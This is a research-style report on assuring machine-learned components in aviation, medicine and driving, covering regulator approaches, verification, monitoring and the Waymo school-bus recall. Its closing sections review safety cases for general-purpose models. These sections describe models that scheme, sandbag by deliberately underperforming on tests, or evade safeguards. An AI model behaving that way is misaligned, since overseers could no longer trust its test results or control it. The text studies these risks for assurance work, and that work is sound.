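| Expected error | Error when the model is used for new predictions | Wastes 0.4 per cent of fuel on average |
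| Confidence | Statistical certainty about the outputs | 95 per cent sure that the waste is below 0.5 per cent |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | One knot more wind moves the advice by one level at most |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Data for every combination of weight, wind and temperature |

Pham argues that verification of a part should not depend on how the developer chooses to build it, because the part's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on that choice.

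There is a good case for this view, because a record of careful data collection shows only that the developers were careful, whereas a record of competent code reviews shows that somebody understood the code. Still, the FAA's objection to evidence about process is a little odd, since it has accepted a great deal of it for decades under DO-178C and its earlier versions.

Measurements also depend on the process that produced the data. Epic's first sepsis model scored respectably against Epic's own labels, and a tester could find the mistake only by asking where those labels came from. The FAA's list includes data completeness, so the two regulators are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Measurements of the finished model should probably be the main evidence, with process evidence to show that those measurements are valid.

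The FAA also wants to know that a component does nothing harmful beyond its intended function, a property it calls innocuity. Its roadmap describes this as the largest challenge for AI. None of the six measurements fully captures it, because testers can measure only the behaviour they think to look for.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The best-documented example of the American approach is Recommended Cruise Level, a function by the large avionics supplier Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the FAA came to accept it.

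Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. The program only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, so it falls under Level D. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The company worked with the FAA for more than a year.

Collins first sent the FAA a paper describing the network, its intended use and its operating conditions. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how the engineers had selected them, and which tools and settings they had used for training. It included test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper that applies to several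 of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. The network was not held to a lower standard for being only one part of a larger piece of software.

This was an achievement because it showed that a regulator and a company could agree on evidence for a neural network without any new law, and it gives anyone with a similar function a precedent. But Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say how accurate the network was or how many cases Collins tested, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the agreement is.

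It also provides little evidence about critical functions, partly because the stakes are low and partly because the network imitates an algorithm that already gives the right answer. Engineers can therefore produce as many correctly labelled examples as they like and check the network on any input they choose. If the network had four inputs, such as weight, wind, temperature and distance, and each were divided into 100 steps, there would be 100 million combinations. At 10,000 a second, engineers could compare the network's answers with stored answers for all of them in less than three hours.

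No such check exists for a network that finds pedestrians, because no algorithm can supply the right answers and nobody could try every possible picture. The pilot can also ignore bad advice from the cruise-level network and lose only fuel. The Collins project tested the paperwork for a learned component under nearly ideal conditions, which was sensible for a first attempt.

### Standards for aircraft, cars and industry

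Since publishing their list of gaps in existing standards, SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a common standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. If the US and European regulators both adopt it, a developer might be able to satisfy them with one set of evidence, as DO-178C now allows for conventional software.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft standard for levels C and D only. Developers cannot use it for a function that the hazard assessment places at a higher level. The draft covers supervised learning that ends before the component enters service, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The committee said the draft takes a "performance-based approach", which partly addresses the FAA's complaint.

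The draft leaves out human factors, which a separate report will cover. This omission is awkward at these levels, where the main safeguard is often a pilot who can reject the advice.

Progress has been slow. A first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. The committee had planned to publish worked examples at about the same time as the standard but now expects them in June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard won't have them.

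The car industry already has a specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers harm caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without one. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, manage each data set through its own life cycle, and write an assurance argument. They also have to justify how good a component such as a pedestrian detector needs to be. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard and is meant to be temporary.

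The ISO/IEC project TS 22440, which covers industry in general, follows a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For Class III, nobody can yet identify such methods. TS 22440 is intended to turn this kind of advice into requirements, with guidance and examples. The classification is useful mainly because it lets an engineer say that a component is not ready. It does not show whether the extra methods for Class II work, which depends on the techniques themselves.

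### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks developers for a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new cases than on the ones they used to develop it. Mathematicians can prove such limits. One of the simplest holds with 95 per cent confidence:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln H + ln 20) ÷ 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and H is the number of models that training could have produced. The more possible models there are, the more likely it is that one fits the training data by luck, so a larger H makes the limit weaker.

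Take the 740 first-layer weights of the small extubation network, ignore the rest, and store each in 8 bits. Each weight then has 256 possible values, so H is 256 multiplied by itself 740 times, and ln H is about 4,103. With 3,641 training patients, the added term is:

√[(4,103 + 3) ÷ 7,282] ≈ 0.75

If the network were wrong for 10 per cent of the training patients, the formula would guarantee only that it is wrong for no more than 85 per cent of new ones, a higher error rate than tossing a coin would give. Reducing the added term to one percentage point would require more than 20 million patients.

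The same formula gives a much better result with test data. The developers have chosen the model before they open the test set, so only one model is in question. H is then 1 and ln H is zero. With the 1,561 Taiwanese test patients, the added term is:

√[3 ÷ 3,122] ≈ 0.03

That is three percentage points, from fewer than half as many patients. Researchers have found tighter formulas for training data, some of which give meaningful figures for real networks, but a separate test set is simpler and usually better.

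Both calculations assume that old and new patients are drawn at random from the same population, so the guarantee does not hold at a hospital with different patients. The limit also applies only to the average error, so a model can meet it and still always fail for one small group. For now, the practical way to meet EASA's request is to test the component carefully on separate data from each place where it will be used.

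### Proving things about a network

Formal verification can give a much stronger guarantee because it covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tested. The two-unit network from earlier, which warns the crew when two altitude readings disagree, is small enough to verify by hand.

Suppose the left reading is higher by d feet, and d is more than 100. Unit 1 gives d, unit 2 gives d − 50, and the output is:

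d + (d − 50) − 150 = 2d − 200

This is above zero whenever d is more than 100, so the network always gives the warning. If the right reading is higher, the output is always −150, so the network never warns. Attempting a proof immediately exposes this fault, which full structural coverage missed, but only because somebody wrote down that the crew need a warning whichever reading is higher.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each unit of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools avoid checking most of these by showing that many units cannot switch within the range in question.

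*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) applies such tools to networks inspired by ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The method finds every instruction that a network might give in each small region of an encounter. It then calculates everywhere the two aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats this until the encounter is over. If none of those positions is a collision, the network is safe. Julian proved this for networks that give either vertical or horizontal instructions, assuming limits on how the aircraft move. When Julian relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

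Verification can also find faults. Cofer (2023) presented an analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The tool Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction. Marabou also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

Exact methods work for networks with hundreds of units, and sometimes a few thousand. Faster methods calculate a range guaranteed to contain each unit's output, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, if two units always give the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a tool that considers them separately can only establish that the difference lies between −1 and 1. The faster methods have handled image networks with millions of weights, mostly for tiny changes to single pictures,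 but the largest AI models have many billions of weights.

Specifying what a network must do may be a harder problem than the network's size. Collision avoidance suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, speeds and angles, and an engineer can state the requirements in those terms. Nobody can write an equation for all the pictures that contain a pedestrian, so even a perfect tool would have no complete requirement to check a pedestrian detector against.

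### Robustness tests and explanations

For images, developers can at least check whether small changes alter the answer. The earlier example was a unit that adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. If its sum is 12 above the threshold for "pedestrian", changing every pixel by 0.01 can't make the unit miss this pedestrian, because that lowers the sum by 10 at most. A change of 0.02 could, because it can lower the sum by 20.

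Robustness tests are most useful when they apply changes that the component will meet in service, such as rain on a lens or an oxygen reading that is two points too low. Small changes to every pixel are easier to analyse, but testing them reveals little about how the component will perform in fog. A proof that a detector is robust to small changes in one picture also does not extend to other pictures, so a detector that is stable around every test picture can still miss a person in a wheelchair.

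Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and assessors from those for the pilots and controllers who use the system. For images, a common method is a heatmap that highlights the pixels that most influenced the result. If it highlights the pavement when the network reports a pedestrian, the developers have a reason to investigate.

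Treating a sensible heatmap as evidence that the network works is risky. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some kinds of heatmap hardly changed. Those kinds therefore cannot show what the network has learned.

Other explanations work by changing an input and watching the output. When the researchers tried this on the extubation prototype by entering better readings for one patient, his estimate more than doubled. The result correctly describes the model, but it does not show that improving those readings would help the patient, because they may only be signs of an illness that causes the failure. A doctor could easily mistake the change in the estimate for the effect of treating the patient.

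EASA accepts that full insight into a model may be impossible and expects extra safety measures in those cases. This approach seems right. Explanations are good at finding faults, so developers should use them early and often, but an assessor should give them little weight as evidence that no faults remain.

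## How is assurance kept valid after the system is deployed and changed?

The evidence in a safety case describes one version of a system at one time. Regulators have therefore traditionally approved a particular design and required the manufacturer to return before making any important change. This works for conventional products because they change slowly and engineers can usually tell which parts of the system a change affects. If a programmer adjusts a parameter in the altitude-hold function, she can trace the change to the requirements and tests it affects and repeat only those tests.

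Retraining a model has no such limits. When developers retrain the extubation network on another year's records, all 740 first-layer weights may change, and developers can't be sure that any particular part of its behaviour has stayed the same. Learned components may also need changing more often. The MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, held a workshop on AI products in February 2026. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, says that existing procedures mostly suit products with fixed functions, whereas an AI product may need updates just to remain as safe as it was.

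### Three ways an approval goes out of date

An update can do harm even when it improves overall accuracy. Suppose the old version of a predictor is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000 and the new one is wrong for 80. If both versions are wrong for only 50 of the same patients, the new version makes 30 mistakes that the old one did not. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version will not expect these mistakes.

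The world can also drift away from the training data while the model stays the same. In the Taiwanese tests, 7.3 per cent of all extubations failed, but only 2.3 per cent of those with a high estimate. Now suppose the hospital begins to admit sicker patients and the overall rate doubles to 14.6 per cent. Even if the model still misses only 23.7 per cent of failures and correctly predicts 80 per cent of successes, the failure rate among patients with a high estimate becomes:

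(0.146 × 0.237) ÷ (0.146 × 0.237 + 0.854 × 0.80) ≈ 4.8 per cent

The predictor no longer meets the 3 per cent limit suggested earlier, although nobody has touched it.

Finally, people change how they use the system. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that clinicians check an AI's work less thoroughly as they grow used to it. They suggested watching for signs such as shorter review times, though these may also mean that clinicians have become quicker.

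Using the model also changes the data available for checking it. If doctors keep patients intubated because the model's estimates are low, nobody learns how many could have breathed without the tube. A model that wrongly discourages extubation could therefore look faultless in the hospital's records, and retraining it on those records may make the bias worse.

### Models that go on learning in service

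A model that is fixed after training changes only when the manufacturer releases a new version, which testers can examine before release. A model that keeps learning in service may change within hours of being tested, and copies in two hospitals will gradually diverge.

A model that keeps learning in operation is never finished, so an assessor can't test a final version and has to judge the learning procedure and whatever limits its effects. This is why EASA and the FAA accept only fixed models for now. Manufacturers can get much of the benefit of continuous learning by collecting data continuously, retraining the model separately from the deployed system, and releasing the new version only if it passes its tests.

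### Indicators tied to claims

Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, developers use safety performance indicators to connect the safety case to what happens in service. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that is evidence that the claim is false, and the developers must correct the system or the argument. Developers choose the thresholds themselves and have to justify them.

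The indicators below relate to claims from the earlier safety case, whereas an ordinary performance measure, such as the extubation predictor's average accuracy, may not relate to any safety claim. The thresholds are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High estimates rarely lead doctors to remove a tube too early | Patients with a high estimate who need a new tube within 48 hours | 5 in 100 |
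| Low estimates rarely lead doctors to leave a tube in too long | Patients with a low estimate whom no doctor reassessed that day | 1 in 50 |
| Doctors never see an estimate based on another patient's data | Estimates of this kind | 1 |
| Doctors consult the predictor only after a successful breathing test | Recorded passes with no matching test in the ventilator's own log | 1 in 200 |

The first threshold is above the 3 per cent limit because a predictor whose true failure rate is within the limit will sometimes exceed it by chance. Suppose the unit extubates 100 patients with high estimates every quarter, and five or more failures trigger an alarm. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, this will happen in about one quarter in twenty, so the unit can expect a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the chance of an alarm is only 56 per cent per quarter.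 The alarm will take nearly two quarters on average, and by then about five more patients will have needed a new tube than at the old rate.

Pooling data from ten hospitals would give a faster answer about the model in general, but it could hide a problem at one of them. Another remedy is to measure things that precede harm. A European Commission paper distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. Researchers tested some leading indicators on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision had an AUC of 0.83. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a fleet with fewer close approaches will have fewer deaths.

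Some engineers want to keep the whole safety case up to date in this way, using live data to reassess its claims. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developers mark the related claim as doubtful, along with every broader claim that depends on it, and decide whether to restrict the system, repair it or switch it off. Good results can also strengthen a claim. A team under pressure may find reasons to raise a threshold after the indicator has crossed it, so the developers should state in the safety case, in advance, who may change a threshold and on what grounds.

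### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

If every retraining needed a new approval, manufacturers might leave an ageing model in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make the changes the FDA has authorised without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

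British law does not yet provide for such plans, although the MHRA supports them. Participants at its workshop assumed that a plan cannot cover changes to a device's intended purpose or risk class. They found it harder to say which other changes are "significant" enough to need a new approval. They doubted that the size of a technical change could determine this, since moving a decimal point on a screen may affect patients more than retraining the model does.

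For the extubation predictor, a plan might sort changes like this:

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrain the same kind of model on recent records of similar patients | Within the plan |
| Move the cut-off for a high estimate, within stated limits | Within the plan, with notice to doctors |
| Accept the same measurements from a new make of ventilator | Within the plan, after a side-by-side comparison |
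| Predict a different outcome, such as the need for an oxygen mask | New approval |
| Include children, or adults who have not passed the breathing test | New approval |
| Show estimates to families without a doctor's interpretation | New approval |
| Drop the daily reassessment of patients with low estimates | New approval |

The last three are close to examples from the workshop. Participants thought that a move from adults to children, a move from professional to lay users, or a reduction in human oversight would probably be significant.

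Before releasing a retrained version, the developers test it on separate data from recent patients. The plan might require no more than 20 failures among 1,000 patients with high estimates, which supports the 3 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence. The new version must also stay within a stated margin for each important group, such as patients with lung disease. The developers count the patients whose labels differ between versions, and doctors review a sample of them. The new version then runs for a month with its estimates hidden from everyone, and one unit uses it before the others.

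A unit with 400 such patients a year would take two and a half years to supply 1,000, and by then the oldest records might no longer be representative. The manufacturer would therefore have to pool data from several hospitals and show that their patients are similar.

Small changes can also add up. If each version is allowed to cause one percentage point more needless delays than the last, five updates could each pass and together add five points. So the plan should compare every new version with the one the regulator originally approved. The workshop's participants wanted plans to track cumulative change, but were unsure when a much-updated product becomes a new one. They also noted that an old test set gradually stops resembling current patients, while replacing it changes the reference point. Running both the original and the new version on both test sets would help separate the effect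 of changing the product from the effect of changing the test set.

The plan must also include criteria for going back to an earlier version. In this example, the hospital would go back if the first indicator crossed its threshold, and would stop using the predictor if the earlier version did no better. According to the workshop report, returning to work without AI can be unrealistic once staffing and routines have come to depend on it. The hospital would therefore need to keep its doctors practised at making decisions without an estimate.

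### What the UK commission recommends

On 10 September 2026, the MHRA published the final report of an independent advisory body, the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commission recommends monitoring AI medical devices continuously in real use throughout their life, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. It also recommends public access to safety information, stronger powers to protect patients, and faster access to products that work.

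These proposals respond to a common complaint in the evidence the commission collected. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports the view that one-off approvals are not enough for products that keep changing. The commission's members had agreed at a meeting in March on the need to consider how to build monitoring into change control plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting*, 2026).

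Continuous monitoring needs cooperation between organisations that hold different information. The manufacturer of an extubation predictor knows what the model estimated, but only the hospital knows which patients needed a new breathing tube. England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, similarly write in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI. They also welcome a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, though the commission can only advise and the government is to respond separately.

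### The UN rules on automated driving

The most ambitious attempt to regulate a learned system throughout its life is for road vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where authorities approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

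Regulation No. 185 would be adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will not bind members that object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

The rules set no maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the January draft of the global regulation, which includes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system). If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The manufacturer must also describe the operating domain, including the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system may drive. Its main duties are these:

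- **Safety case.** It must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Safety management system.** It must have an organised way of managing safety from development to use on the road, with regular internal and independent audits.
- **Credible testing.** It must use simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that its simulations are realistic enough to rely on.
- **Reporting in service.** It must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis.
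- **Data recording.** Vehicles must store safety-related data, protect it from tampering and make it available in a standard format.

Most virtual miles take little effort to accumulate, so the credibility of the simulation matters. Suppose a simulated car stops in 22 metres and the real one needs 25 on the same surface. A million simulated emergency stops would all repeat that three-metre error, and an authority needs to know this before it gives them any weight. The authority may also ask for demonstrations and further tests.

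The standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard, with no method presumed better than another. Manufacturers could therefore define that driver differently, and national authorities would have to judge whether each definition was reasonable.

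The global regulation does not change US law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country follows its own process and notifies the forum if it cannot adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not adopt the regulation, although it may influence what American regulators expect. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

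Work on amendments began before the rules took effect. According to documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists for October 2026, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment method and some assessment methods have no matching requirement. Japan wants to examine systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may not be able to tell why such a system crashed. The European Commission proposes that manufacturers have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

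### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop as required. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's explanation that a software fault contributed to cases in which cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on.

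*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the official dates for the investigation and the recall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software |
| 22 September | A Waymo in Atlanta fails to stay stopped for a school bus |
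| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo releases corrected software and reassures the Austin school district |
| 17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles have the correction |
| 10 December | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |

NHTSA said that Waymo had repaired every affected vehicle by 17 November, more than three weeks before the formal recall (Claims Journal, 2025). Nobody had to bring a car to a garage for the repair. Correcting a whole fleet this quickly is an advantage over conventional recalls, in which some owners never respond. But the faulty release had also gone to a whole fleet, and the repair was not complete until 89 days later.

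The correction did not end the violations. The Austin school district had documented 19, and its lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November (quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Those five are weak evidence against the new software, because some of the cars may not have received it until 17 November. The incidents the NTSB lists on 12 and 14 January are stronger evidence, because they happened well after the repair. The district counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), while Education Week (2026) gives 23.

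The incident of 12 January differed from the original fault. The empty taxi stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. A safety case for this function therefore needs a claim that remote assistants answer correctly, or that the car will remain stopped when its cameras show an extended stop arm. Britain has suggested that the UN group look further at remote assistance.

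Waymo said that after the update its cars handled these situations better than human drivers. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, but a competent and careful driver stops. Measuring how much the update helped would require the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses, before and after the update. The Austin counts do not include encounters, so they show that the problem continued but not whether it became rarer.

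### Does monitoring add evidence or postpone it?

Supporters of monitoring can point out that some evidence can be gathered only in service. No developer could drive hundreds of millions of miles before launch, and no trial of an extubation predictor can include patients who will arrive in five years. A regulator who demanded complete evidence in advance would keep out products that save lives, and would still be unprepared for drift. On this view, testing continues after approval, and a claim deserves more confidence than it had at the start if years of monitoring with well-chosen indicators have not contradicted it.

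The opposing view is that monitoring lets a company sell a product first and learn whether it is safe later, while other people bear the risk. Children in Austin did not agree to take part in a test of Waymo's software. The school district documented the violations with cameras on its buses and repeatedly asked the company to keep its taxis away at the start and end of the school day until the problem was fixed. A regulator who expects good monitoring may also accept weaker evidence before deployment. Once hospitals or passengers depend on a product, withdrawing it is much harder than refusing to approve it would have been.

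Both sides are right about different failures. Monitoring can support a claim if someone set the threshold beforehand, people outside the company can see the results, and somebody has the power to stop the system. Starting with a small fleet also helps, though less than it may seem. If it takes three incidents to reveal a fault, a small fleet will have about three before anyone notices, as a large one will, but over a longer period. The small fleet helps after that, because fewer cars keep making the mistake while engineers work on the repair.

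When one failure can kill hundreds of people, even a prompt signal comes too late. The Lion Air crash was a clear warning, but the 737 MAX kept flying with new instructions to pilots, and 157 more people died in a second crash. Monitoring is better suited to an extubation unit, because a failed extubation is dangerous but usually treatable. Its developers can estimate in advance that if failures rose from 2 to 5 per cent, about five extra patients would probably have an emergency before the alarm. They should put that figure in the safety case so that the hospital can decide whether the expected benefit justifies the risk.

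## Can a general-purpose model be assured when its use is not known in advance?

The change control plan for the extubation predictor works because the predictor has a known purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose when its maker finishes training it. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise a document, write a program or hold a conversation. Hazard analysis starts from what a system will do, where and for whom, and the maker cannot know this until somebody builds the model into a product.

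*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so designers limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably those who maintain it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. A hazard analysis of the robot in the care home would be of little use in the factory.

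The car standard ISO 26262 offers a partial solution by letting a supplier analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", which in practice means assuming how carmakers will use it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor at every wheel, a motor at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the rear. A failed motor at one wheel might pull the car sideways, while a failed motor on an axle might only slow it down. Analysing every layout takes more work than analysing one real design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor has layouts, and nobody can list them all.

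### One model in two hospital products

Suppose a company builds the same language model into two products for a hospital. One phones patients after they go home, asks how they feel, and alerts a nurse if they mention an urgent symptom. The other reads an intensive care patient's notes and recommends whether to remove the breathing tube. The model's maker has found that it overlooks an important fact in 1 of every 200 medical texts. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

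If 1 patient in 50 mentions an urgent symptom, the first product will miss one in:

1/200 × 1/50 = 1 in 10,000 calls

Every intensive care patient's notes contain facts that matter to the decision, so as many as 1 in 200 of the second product's recommendations may be based on incomplete information. That is fifty times as often as for the first product, although the model and its error rate are the same. The harm and the chance of avoiding it also differ. A patient at home may call an ambulance anyway, and a doctor at the bedside may notice what the model missed.

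Of these figures, the model's maker knows only the 1 in 200. Even that may not hold for a frightened patient on a bad phone line if the maker tested the model only on typed notes.

| Claim | Who could support it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks an important fact in at most 1 in 200 texts of a stated kind | Model maker | Tests on many such texts |
| The model will not change without 90 days' notice | Model maker | A contract and release records |
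| The test texts resemble this hospital's notes and calls | Product maker, with the hospital | A comparison with local samples |
| A nurse hears of every urgent symptom within a day, even if the model misses it | Product maker and hospital | Trial calls and staffing records |
| Doctors reject most of the wrong extubation recommendations | Hospital | Realistic cases that include wrong advice |
| At most 3 per cent of patients recommended for extubation need a new tube within 48 hours | Product maker, with the hospital | Patient outcomes |

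The hospital can test the model, but it cannot inspect the training data or prevent the supplier updates that Lee and colleagues warn about. Without the promise in the second row, an update could suddenly invalidate the evidence in the last two rows.

### One flaw in many products

Safety cases for separate products can also miss a risk that the products share. Suppose 50 hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 2 per cent chance in any year of developing a fault that forces staff to stop using it. On average, one hospital a year loses its model, and its neighbours can help. If all 50 hospitals use the same model, the average is still one a year, but each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that every hospital loses the model at once. Each hospital's safety case could correctly give the 2 per cent figure without showing that all the hospitals could lose the model together.

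McDermid and colleagues compare such risks to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. They ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time.

A shared model can also weaken the protection inside one product, just as shared training data can weaken the protection from using two pedestrian detectors. If a developer uses a second copy of the model to check the first, both may overlook the same fact. Fine-tuning, or further training, on medical texts may not help if the weakness comes from the original model.

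### The first safety cases for general-purpose models

AI companies have concentrated on severe harms that do not depend on a particular product. For instance, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or it might escape its developers' control. After government summits in Britain and South Korea, 16 developers agreed to publish frameworks for managing such risks.

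In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI that use four kinds of argument, which McDermid and colleagues summarise:

- **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing the harm.
- **Control:** existing safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts judges that the model is safe.

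McDermid and colleagues doubt that an inability argument can be strong when nobody fully understands the model. They are more sceptical of deference, because the adviser may share the flaws of the model it assesses. The AI company Anthropic published sketches of parts of a safety case in November 2024, and Google DeepMind published a fuller case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

These arguments differ from a safety case for a car's brakes. Brake engineers start from a hazard, such as losing the brakes at speed, trace its possible causes and show that it will be rare enough. An AI company that argues from inability has to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Making the model more capable may invalidate that argument, whereas better brakes strengthen the engineers' case. Brakes also work the same whether or not someone is testing them, but a model might recognise a test and deliberately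 do badly, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

AI companies also have few agreed safety targets. McDermid and colleagues note that conventional engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours, while tens of per cent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards can succeed. They add that whether this success rate is acceptable depends on how people use the model, which the companies' frameworks largely leave out.

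### What reviewers found in DeepMind's case

DeepMind's safety case concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, such a model would need both the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging from its performance on test tasks.

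*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing. Each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

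They first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked each step of the argument, drew up their own account of how the model could cause harm, and wrote three countercases. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and for releasing its tests, but found that the case lacked several things that safety engineers expect.

The reviewers could not tell whether the system in the claim was only the model or also included the tools, memory and monitoring software around it. This matters because a model that seems to know little about its situation in a test may learn more from stored notes or web access. The case also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

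DeepMind did not grade the use's criticality, meaning how serious a failure would be, so nobody could judge how much evidence was enough. Using the car standard's factors, the reviewers estimated that the use was probably highly critical. DeepMind had also not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

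**When the case lapses.** DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, but its developers were working to improve some of them, including planning and awareness of context, because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify which model version and uses it covered, and which test results would invalidate it.

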